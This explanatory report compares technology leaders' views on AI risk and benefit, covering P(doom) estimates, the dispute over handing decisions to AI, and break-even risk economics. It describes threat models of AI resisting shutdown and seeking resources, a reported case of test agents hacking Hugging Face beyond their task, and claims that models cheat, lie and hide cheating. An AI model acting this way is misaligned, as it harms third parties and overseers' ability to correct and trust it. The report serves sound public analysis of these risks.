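# Optimism and pessimism about AI among technology leaders: weighing a large upside against a large downside

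## What optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about

Optimists and pessimists about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether very powerful AI systems will leave the world better or worse off. Both views have prominent supporters among the people who build and fund the technology. Outsiders find the dispute hard to follow, partly because many who expect a good outcome also see a real chance of a disaster from which humanity would never recover.

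AI researchers in general hold similarly mixed expectations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these "net optimists" gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. The paper's 2024 preprint reports that 64% of respondents put some probability on both extremes.

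The technology leaders in this dispute are heads and founders of AI and chip companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia; large investors, such as Marc Andreessen; and scientists who built the field, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The three scientists shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

### The terms

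Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Karnofsky (2016), whose *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also gave a more detailed test that an AI system can pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives a change that large. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016, for roughly what human workers cost. Or it could drive the change directly, for instance as a technology of surveillance or war. Being hugely popular is not enough for a product to qualify. Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser (2019) complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who came across the short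 definition misunderstood it.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Karnofsky pointed out that AI could be transformative without it. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up research enormously while remaining worse than people at much else. A leader can therefore promise rapid medical progress without promising superintelligence, but scenarios in which humans permanently lose control usually assume a system at or above human level in all areas.

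Those scenarios start with a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways alignment can fail. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the system meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose, much as people exploit loopholes in a law. Or developers may specify the goal well, but the system may still learn a different one that leads it to behave correctly throughout training and testing and wrongly afterwards.

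*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the further steps from there to disaster. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a capable system would tend to seek both. If AI systems can also improve themselves, each improvement makes the next one easier, and their abilities may quickly surpass human ones. When people then notice that the goal is wrong and try to switch the system off or change it, the system has a reason to resist and the means to succeed. A sceptic can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one of these steps.

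An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. But Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms, and would themselves reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The difference matters when interpreting probability estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a June 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In that study, a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Humanity would easily survive a $100 billion loss, though it would be serious.

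P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. People often give it without a date or conditions, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites values as far apart as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from LeCun.

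The last term is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose that building powerful AI has a 90% chance of an outcome worth +100, in whatever unit one likes, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −500. Then

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 90 − 50 = +40.

If the catastrophe is twice as bad, at −1,000, the total falls to −10 even though the probabilities stay the same. The calculation assumes that extinction and better medicine can be measured on the same scale, and some people will object to that assumption.

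### Five claims inside one word

Journalists and websites sort people in this debate along a line, with some odd results. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, puts Amodei among the "doomers", although his company builds some of the most advanced AI. The website Doom or Bloom lists the researcher Timnit Gebru close to Hinton, towards the "doom" end, although their reasons for concern are nearly opposite. Hinton left Google to warn of AI's dangers, while Gebru is a prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk and wants attention on the harm that AI does now.

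The line fails because a person who professes optimism about AI may be making any of five claims:

- powerful AI will arrive soon;
- catastrophe is unlikely;
- the benefits will be very large;
- the result will beat some stated alternative;
- people can still change the outcome.

Timing causes the most confusion. Investors call people optimists if they expect powerful AI soon, but in the debate about extinction, the belief that it is far off is a reason for calm. The same person can therefore be optimistic about safety and pessimistic about the technology's progress. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show. Ten speakers relied on one of the main arguments for optimism about existential risk, that no credible near-term path to superintelligence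 exists.

Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun's and Yampolskiy's reasoning about the likelihood of catastrophe. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, countermeasures to keep pace as they have for earlier technologies, and many well-behaved AI systems to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more, without a single unrecoverable failure. They disagree about how fast the technology will advance and whether people will get a second chance after it fails.

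That second question is also the fifth claim, about whether people can change the outcome, and it is separate from the probability. Two leaders may both say 10%, with one meaning a chance that nobody can change and the other meaning that the figure would be 2% with enough effort and 30% without. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. He also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better than the best human scientists at technical research. Agreement averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI built soon and 1.8 among those who wanted it never built.

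Optimists and pessimists disagree least about whether AI could bring large benefits. Bengio and colleagues warn of an irreversible loss of control but still want AI to accelerate science and medicine. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. They are therefore pessimistic about autonomous agents compared with another kind of powerful AI, and we can infer little about how they would compare either kind with having no powerful AI. Field asked about this comparison separately, with four options for when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most of the safety researchers in his sample chose "eventually, but not soon", which is neither clearly optimistic nor clearly pessimistic.

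People tend to accept or reject the five claims together, although they could consistently accept some and reject the rest. Field found two sets of beliefs, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who held the first also tended to want AGI sooner. His evidence is weak because about one in ten of the people he invited responded, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme.

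Optimists and pessimists about AI seem to disagree more about how the world works and what will happen than about what they value. Koçak and colleagues traced opposed conclusions about existential risk back to their root disagreements, and found that about 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts, and only 11% values. These figures call for caution because language models did the sorting, the speakers were podcast guests, who are an unusual sample, and the models had to infer more than 40% of the speakers' value premises, which were left unstated. If the pattern is even roughly right, evidence could help settle most of this dispute.

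### Two leaders who both say 10%

Two hypothetical company heads, Ruth and Viktor, both put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, but Ruth calls herself an optimist and Viktor calls himself a pessimist. Their estimate is realistic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of about 10–25% in interviews while their companies kept building AI.

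| Claim | Ruth | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of transformative AI | In about fifteen years | In about three years |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Value of a good outcome | +100 | +100 |
| Alternative in mind | No powerful AI, ever | The same AI, ten years later |
| Room to change the outcome | Mistakes will show early, and people will fix them | Competition leaves nobody free to act on warnings |

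If both also value catastrophe at −500, going ahead is worth +40 to each of them, by the calculation above. Ruth compares this with a world without powerful AI, which she values at 0, and concludes that AI is a good bet. Viktor compares it with doing ten more years of safety research first. He thinks this would cut the risk to 3% but delay the benefits, making success worth 90 instead of 100. His alternative is worth 0.97 × 90 − 0.03 × 500, or about +72, so he considers +40 a poor result, but he expects the industry to go ahead anyway.

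Viktor and Ruth agree that AI is better than no AI at all, because 40 is more than 0. They disagree about a ten-year delay. Ruth thinks people learn to make AI safe by building and using it, so waiting would leave the risk at 10% and only postpone the gains. By her estimate, the delay would yield 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = +31, which is less than 40. She and Viktor differ on how much a delay would reduce the risk because they differ on how mistakes come to light and who is free to correct them. An interviewer who asked only for p(doom) would not discover this disagreement, since both would answer 10%.

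### What "net positive" leaves open

Leaders often sum up their view by saying that AI will be "net positive", meaning better on balance than the alternative. The phrase has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the alternative, whose interests count, and the time span.

Ruth and Viktor had two alternatives in mind, and company heads often have a third, in which a rival builds the same thing. OpenAI was founded partly because of such a comparison. According to eNCA, its early backers, including Musk, feared that Google, which they did not trust, would end up in control of AI. Even a very dangerous project can count as net positive if the alternative is a reckless rival building it, but the same project may be far worse than an alternative in which everybody moves more slowly.

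People can disagree about whose interests count even when nobody fears extinction. Koçak and colleagues compare Altman with the investor Ray Dalio on employment. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman expects a richer and better society to result and sees no cause for concern, while Dalio holds that a change can be beneficial on average and still call for an emergency plan for those it harms. Their disagreement is partly factual, about how widely the gains will spread, but it is also about what the winners owe the losers, and adding up the gains and losses cannot settle that. A speaker may also count only people now alive or include future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Some would include AI systems as well, and 57% of Field's respondents agreed that some of these systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about.

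The time span alone can determine whether AI's total effect is positive or negative. If a transition did society 10 units of net harm a year for twenty years and then brought 5 units of net benefit a year, the total would be −200 after twenty years, return to zero in year sixty, and be positive from then on. A worker who lost a career in the second year and an economist looking back after a century could disagree about whether the transition was a loss or a gain, and both could be describing it accurately.

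A judgement with this many parts needs checking one part at a time, so this report begins with what technology leaders have said and which of the five claims they were addressing. It then covers how to weigh a large gain against a risk of catastrophe, the advantages and disadvantages of waiting, and the hope that society will muddle through, correcting mistakes as they occur without a complete plan. Surveys of experts and scored forecasts then provide an outside comparison, and the leaders' interests and earlier predictions help in judging how far to trust them. The report ends with an assessment of which of the leaders' conclusions the evidence supports.

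## What technology leaders have said

In September 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He treated the attack as a sign of the damage that more capable systems could do without safeguards. Other leaders were divided over his request. Reuters lists Altman and Musk, along with Amodei, as supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted each company to handle safety itself, and Huang saw no need for new rules. The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" would not have predicted this split, since Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

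### Leaders who see little danger

Huang gave the firmest denial, telling CBS News that autumn that there was no chance of the world ending in 2030, according to Reuters. The year probably comes from a warning then in the news. In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Martindale (2026) reports an Anthropic whistleblower's claim that AI could "kill us all" by 2030, and Huang's view that such worries are "made up". His denial doesn't cover later decades, so someone who feared a loss of control in 2045 could agree with it. Huang also argued that governments should apply existing laws on cybersecurity and liability before writing new ones. That could be sound advice even if the danger were large, so it reveals little about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

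In October 2024 LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal*, without giving a timeframe, that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that the language models of the time were less intelligent than a cat, in that they lacked a cat's memory, ability to plan and grasp of the physical world. The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 therefore do not refute him directly, but they make his comparison sound much less reassuring.

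In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that living things have goals because evolution made them compete to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it wants nothing. The last step is weak because a program can work towards an objective without wanting it in any human sense, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond the test that OpenAI had set them. One hack doesn't show that AI would ever try to kill people, but it does undermine Andreessen's reason for ruling that out.

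Zuckerberg said each laboratory had the responsibility, motive and means to train its models safely at whatever pace that required, and that competition and accountability gave companies enough reason to act alone. He offered no probability of catastrophe. His argument works best where a careless company bears most of the harm it causes, as the maker of a faulty product often does. But the Hugging Face attack harmed a different company from the one running the test, and an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to hold the developer to account. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, drew the opposite conclusion from the year's incidents. He called for new safety laws and complained that a washing machine has to meet more safety rules than AI does.

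### Leaders who expect large gains and grant a serious risk

Amodei's statements look inconsistent if read as estimates of the same quantity. At a conference run by the news site Axios in September 2025, he put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly". Four months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he judged the odds to be good if people acted decisively and carefully. He also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, and warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he later rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices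 can make it very small.

The statements fit together if the 25% is partly a forecast of human behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 2% if people make good choices and 48% if they make bad ones, and that each is equally likely. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 48% = 25%.

A person who believed this could say "25%", "our odds are good if we act" and "the right choices make the risk very small" without contradiction. The position depends on whether good choices would bring the risk down to something like 2%. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei says they would but doesn't argue for it. He grants that careless developers make matters worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right,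 a world in which every company copied those standards would still be in great danger.

Altman holds the same two expectations. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Altman gave his reason in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026): "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." He gave no probability for this. He would raise the limits as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable.

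Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's September essay. He gave his own best-known estimate in March 2024, when he told an audience in California that he probably agreed with Hinton on a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending humanity. In the same answer he said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. Musk is therefore optimistic that AI is worth building, though his estimate of the risk is pessimistic by almost any standard that people apply to other technologies, such as aircraft.

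Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has declined to put a number on the risk from AI. In a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, he said a number would imply more precision than anyone has, but that the risk was certainly above zero and probably not negligible. His answer is arguably more informative than a percentage because it conveys how little he thinks anyone knows about the risk.

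Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, mostly worries about harms that a society could survive. He told Reuters that no government was ready for the changes AI will bring to society. He has been hopeful about AI in health care, and more recently has warned about jobs, attacks and people's dependence on AI companions. He wants an international organisation to manage the technology. Because a society could survive all these harms, neither his worries nor his hopes for medicine indicate how high his P(doom) is.

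Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would be a greater challenge than any people have faced. He added that control might be impossible if the system believed it was conscious and entitled to rights, so he objects to the way Anthropic trains its Claude models on ideas about consciousness and welfare.

### Researchers who put the danger first

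Some of the gravest recent warnings come from people inside the industry. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible. In lectures he gave in November 2026, speaking only for himself, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes they will do better, but he thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He and Amodei both think carelessness is very dangerous, but Christiano expects much less than Amodei does from the care people are likely to take.

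His reasons concern training, which rewards models for high scores. Models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and when developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to hide it better. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might even succeed. One incident is weak evidence for such a large forecast, because it lacked the two features that would turn a damaging hack into a catastrophe. It does count against the idea that such behaviour could only occur in science fiction.

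Hinton's estimate is probably the most widely quoted. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. Earlier that year, he had explained that his own judgement put the risk above 50%, but he lowered it to 10–20% because people whose opinions he respected thought the risk was smaller. Most people who repeat "10–20%" leave out this adjustment, so readers take the range for Hinton's own view of the evidence.

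Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, is at the pessimistic extreme. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title nearly states their full position, but they limit the claim to superintelligence built with methods and understanding anything like today's. Yudkowsky does not think extinction is inevitable, because governments could forbid the attempt, and he wants them to.

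Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" "Could" is compatible with a probability of 1% as well as 90%, though people quote such sentences as if they were forecasts.

### The statements side by side

The table lists the main statements, latest first.

| Person | Date | Claim | Event | Time span | Condition | Stated probability |
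|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Nov 2026 | AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond control | Loss of human control | None | Nobody sets limits | None |
| Amodei | Nov 2026 | The right choices can make the risks very small | Misuse or loss of control | None | Developers and governments choose well | "Very small" |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Takeover is roughly a coin flip | AI takeover | None | People build AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
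| Huang | Autumn 2026 | There is no chance of it | End of the world | 2030 | None | Zero |
| Zuckerberg | Autumn 2026 | Each laboratory has the motive and means to train safely | Unsafe models | None | None | None |
| Gates | Autumn 2026 | No government is ready | Social upheaval | None | None | None |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | The odds are good | Overcoming the risks | None | People act decisively and carefully | "Good" |
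| Amodei | Sept 2025 | Things may go "really, really badly" | Undefined bad outcome | None | None | 25% |
| Yudkowsky | Sept 2025 | Everyone will die | Extinction | None | Somebody builds superintelligence with current methods | Near certainty |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | The risk is above zero and probably not negligible | Existential catastrophe | None | None | Declined to give one |
| Hinton | Dec 2024 | AI may wipe out humanity | Extinction | 30 years | None | 10–20% |
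| LeCun | Oct 2024 | The threat is "complete B.S." | Threat to humanity | None | None | None |
| Musk | Mar 2024 | AI may end humanity, but the good outcome outweighs the bad | End of humanity | None | None | 10–20% |
| Andreessen | June 2023 | The idea is a category error | AI deciding to kill humanity | None | None | None |

Apart from Huang's zero, five of the fourteen rows contain something close to a number, and almost no two of the five measure the same thing. Amodei's 25% may include outcomes that people would survive, such as a lasting dictatorship, while Hinton's range covers only extinction. Amodei's figure for extinction alone could well be lower than Hinton's. *The Economics of p(doom)* combines these different outcomes in the 10–25% range it gives for Altman, Amodei and Musk.

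Differences in time span can make people seem further apart than they are. Take the middle of Hinton's range, 15% over thirty years, and suppose for simplicity that the risk is the same every year. The annual risk *r* must then satisfy

(1 − *r*)³⁰ = 0.85,

which makes *r* about 0.54%. Over the four years from late 2026 to the end of 2030, this adds up to about 2%. On the exact claim that Huang made to CBS, then, the gap between him and a person with Hinton's estimate might be the gap between 0% and 2%. Hinton would probably not spread the risk evenly, because he expects AI to grow more capable, but that would make the share before 2030 smaller still unless he thought the dangerous systems were very close.

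The conditions attached to each estimate matter even more. Christiano's 50% applies if the world takes no particular care, and Yudkowsky's near certainty applies if somebody builds superintelligence. Comparing either with Amodei's 25% requires knowing how likely each man thinks his condition is. If Yudkowsky gave governments a 30% chance of preventing superintelligence for good, his unconditional figure would be about 70%.

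Musk's and Hinton's figures look the most alike, but they are not independent. Musk said he agreed with Hinton, who had already moved his own figure towards the opinions of others. Treating the two as separate evidence for "10–20%" therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

### Changes of mind since 2015

In a 2015 essay, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. Since then, his account of how things might go wrong has changed more than his level of concern. The Washington Times (2025) reports that at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 he described three "scary categories". The first is a malicious person misusing AI, and the second is an AI system taking over. In the third, society comes to depend on systems it cannot understand and drifts in a strange direction "without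 a drop of malevolence from anyone". He said that people were working to prevent the first two, but he offered no similar reassurance about the third.

He later changed his position on speed. In September 2026 he wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. When he proposed limits on superintelligence two months later, he admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". His fear of drift in 2025 leads naturally to such limits, since a society can only correct systems that it understands well enough to see where they are taking it. OpenAI's own incidents that summer are also a likely cause, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

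Musk's beliefs about AI have been more consistent than his actions. In 2015 he signed an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. In March 2023 he signed the best-known letter in this debate, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No laboratory stopped, and within months Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI. By September 2026 he again supported a slowdown, this time a coordinated one. This may be hypocrisy, or he may want everyone to slow down but see no use in doing so alone.

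In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, a much wider group signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that made the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Gates, Hinton and Bengio all signed. The pause letter had asked companies to make a difficult change by a certain date, and most of their heads did not sign it. The later statement gave no probability and called for no specific action, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. The signatures are good evidence that these leaders took the possibility seriously in 2023, but they give little indication of how likely the leaders thought it was.

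Hinton joined the debate that same month, when he left Google. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did, and this changed his mind about the danger.

Bengio, by contrast, has become more optimistic. He signed both documents in 2023 and described his work afterwards as an attempt to find a way out. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen by a big margin over the previous year because his research on Scientist AI, the system without goals of its own, had convinced him that a technical solution was possible. This is optimism about whether people can change the outcome, the last of the five claims. A company would still have to choose the safer design over a more profitable agent, and Bengio's research cannot show whether one will.

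### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders quarrelled about whether people should let AI make important decisions once it makes them better than humans do, a question that estimates of catastrophe leave out. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Earlier that month Altman had said that curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" in exchange.

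Neither man named a target. Three days after Wang's post, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) connected their remarks to a view inside Anthropic. Mills's unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that people ought to drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, they say, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, people who insist on keeping control will cause avoidable deaths. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

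Both sides can quote Amodei. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where AI would make better decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in humans, on principles that might derive from human values.

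Anthropic's CEO responded to the Axios report the day it appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that the CEO opposes letting AI govern but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug without constant human direction. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the CEO's demand that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The CEO also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products.

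The distinction fits most of Amodei's earlier statements, since a safety-critical decision in a hospital or a car is a task. It does not easily fit an economy in which AI systems distribute the rewards, which looks more like government. He had only called that future possible, and he did not return to it in his reply. The claim about Anthropic's employees is harder to assess, because it comes from anonymous sources and competitors had reasons to welcome it.

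The critics were also answering people who predict a handover without wanting one. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave his own view that the industry has an unspoken expectation that humans will stop being the main force in society. He adapted the essay from a lecture in which he said people expected this because they thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Musk made a similar prediction when he said superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described meeting an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory in San Francisco who expected permanent rule by a benevolent AI. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other once superintelligence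 arrived, and that this one was much better than everyone dying.

Altman might well agree with that employee's ranking of the three outcomes, but the two would still disagree about whether people have a choice about building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather give up on it than have people lose control of the future because of it, which assumes that not building it is an option.

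Other people disagree about the ranking itself, and then even complete agreement on the probabilities does not help. Imagine two forecasters who both expect a 10% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of permanent rule by a benevolent AI, and a 60% chance that people keep control and enjoy the benefits. Both value human control with the benefits at +100 and extinction at −500. The first, who thinks that being governed well matters more than governing, values benevolent AI rule at +80. The second regards it as a kind of captivity, and values it at −200. Their totals are

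first: 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 − 0.1 × 500 = +34

second: 0.6 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 − 0.1 × 500 = −50.

If asked for P(doom), the first would probably say 10% and the second 40%, because the second would also count permanent rule by AI as a catastrophe. A listener would conclude that they disagreed about how dangerous the technology was, although they expect the same things to happen. Permanence also matters a lot, because a handover that voters could reverse would be closer to the way people already delegate decisions to central banks and courts.

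Alignment research cannot settle this disagreement, because the benevolent ruler in the example is an AI system that does what its developers intended. OpenAI's November proposal similarly warned that even a perfectly aligned system could end up outside human control. On the same day, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would do all the research that produces their successors. The two companies were asking for fairly similar restraints within a week of their public quarrel. Their differences about a good outcome would matter more later, if people had to decide whether to keep overruling an AI system with a long record of better decisions.

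## How much risk of catastrophe a large gain could justify

Musk's view that AI is worth building despite a 10–20% chance of ending humanity could be right, but only if AI would make life much better. To work out how much better, economists calculate the break-even risk, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still no worse than the alternative.

### The break-even formula

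Let V(AI) be the value of the future if powerful AI goes well, V(no AI) the value of a future without it, and *p* the probability that AI causes human extinction. If extinction has a value of 0, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − *p*) × V(AI), and going ahead is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × V(AI) > V(no AI).

The two sides are equal at the break-even risk, *p**:

*p** = 1 − V(no AI) / V(AI).

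If AI would make the future twice as valuable, *p** is 50%. If AI would make it only 10% more valuable, *p** is about 9%.

Giving extinction a value of 0 only sets where the scale starts, and extinction still means losing everything the future would have been worth. Ruth and Viktor, the imaginary company heads, used a scale on which a world without AI was worth 0, success +100 and catastrophe −500. Adding 500 to each number puts catastrophe at 0, no AI at 500 and success at 600, so the break-even risk is 1 − 500/600, or about 17%. Ruth thought AI a good bet because her estimate of the risk was lower, at 10%.

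Those values were invented. To choose better ones, an economist needs to know how much people gain from being richer and how that gain compares with the value of being alive.

### Why great wealth justifies less risk than one might expect

The more people already consume, the less they gain from consuming a little more. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to describe how quickly this gain shrinks. When a person's consumption doubles, the benefit of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

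The same number, γ, also measures aversion to risk. Suppose a coin toss will permanently either double a person's consumption or cut it. Someone with a γ of 1 would accept the toss if the cut were no more than half. With a γ of 2 the limit is a third, and with a γ of 3 it is about a quarter.

Calling present consumption 1, the well-being *u* that a person gets in a year from consumption *c* is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + ln *c* if γ = 1

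*u*(*c*) = *ū* − 1 / [(γ − 1) × *c*^(γ−1)] if γ is more than 1.

The constant *ū* reflects how much better it is to be alive than dead, and must be estimated from evidence. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) estimated it from the value that American policymakers place on preventing a death, about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption was around $40,000 a year, so a year of life was worth about six years' consumption. Present well-being is therefore 6, so *ū* is 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3.

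Now suppose that AI makes everybody ten times richer for good and changes nothing else.

| γ | Well-being now | Well-being at ten times the consumption | Break-even risk | Highest possible well-being | Break-even risk with unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | No limit | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 7 | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 6.5 | 8% |

With a γ of 2, well-being cannot rise above 7, however much consumption grows. A tenfold rise in consumption brings nine-tenths of the possible improvement, and any further rise, even to infinity, increases the acceptable risk by only one percentage point. With a γ of 1, well-being has no ceiling because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so a large enough rise in consumption can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

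Longer life raises the break-even risk much more than economic growth does. If AI also doubled everybody's lifespan, a person with a γ of 2 would get twice as many years, each worth 6.9. The value of success would rise to 13.8, compared with 6 for life today, and the break-even risk would rise to 1 − 6/13.8, or about 57%. A fourth car adds little for someone who already has three, but a second century of good life could be worth as much as the first. An optimist who accepts a 20% risk to cure ageing therefore has a much stronger case than one who accepts it for economic growth.

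The break-even risk also depends on how rich a person is to begin with. For someone who consumes a quarter of the American average, the same tenfold rise with a γ of 2 increases well-being from 3 to 6.6, and the break-even risk is 55%. For someone who consumes four times the average, well-being rises from 6.75 to 6.975, and the break-even risk is 3%. Jones concludes that poor people generally have more reason than rich people to gamble on AI. By this reasoning, wealthy technology leaders should be among the most cautious.

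### Jones's estimates

In the simplest version of his model, Jones lets society choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but might kill everybody. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption, so they have more to lose from the same risk. They should stop when that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If the risk is 1% a year, they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, up from 6 at the start. With a γ of 1, that takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

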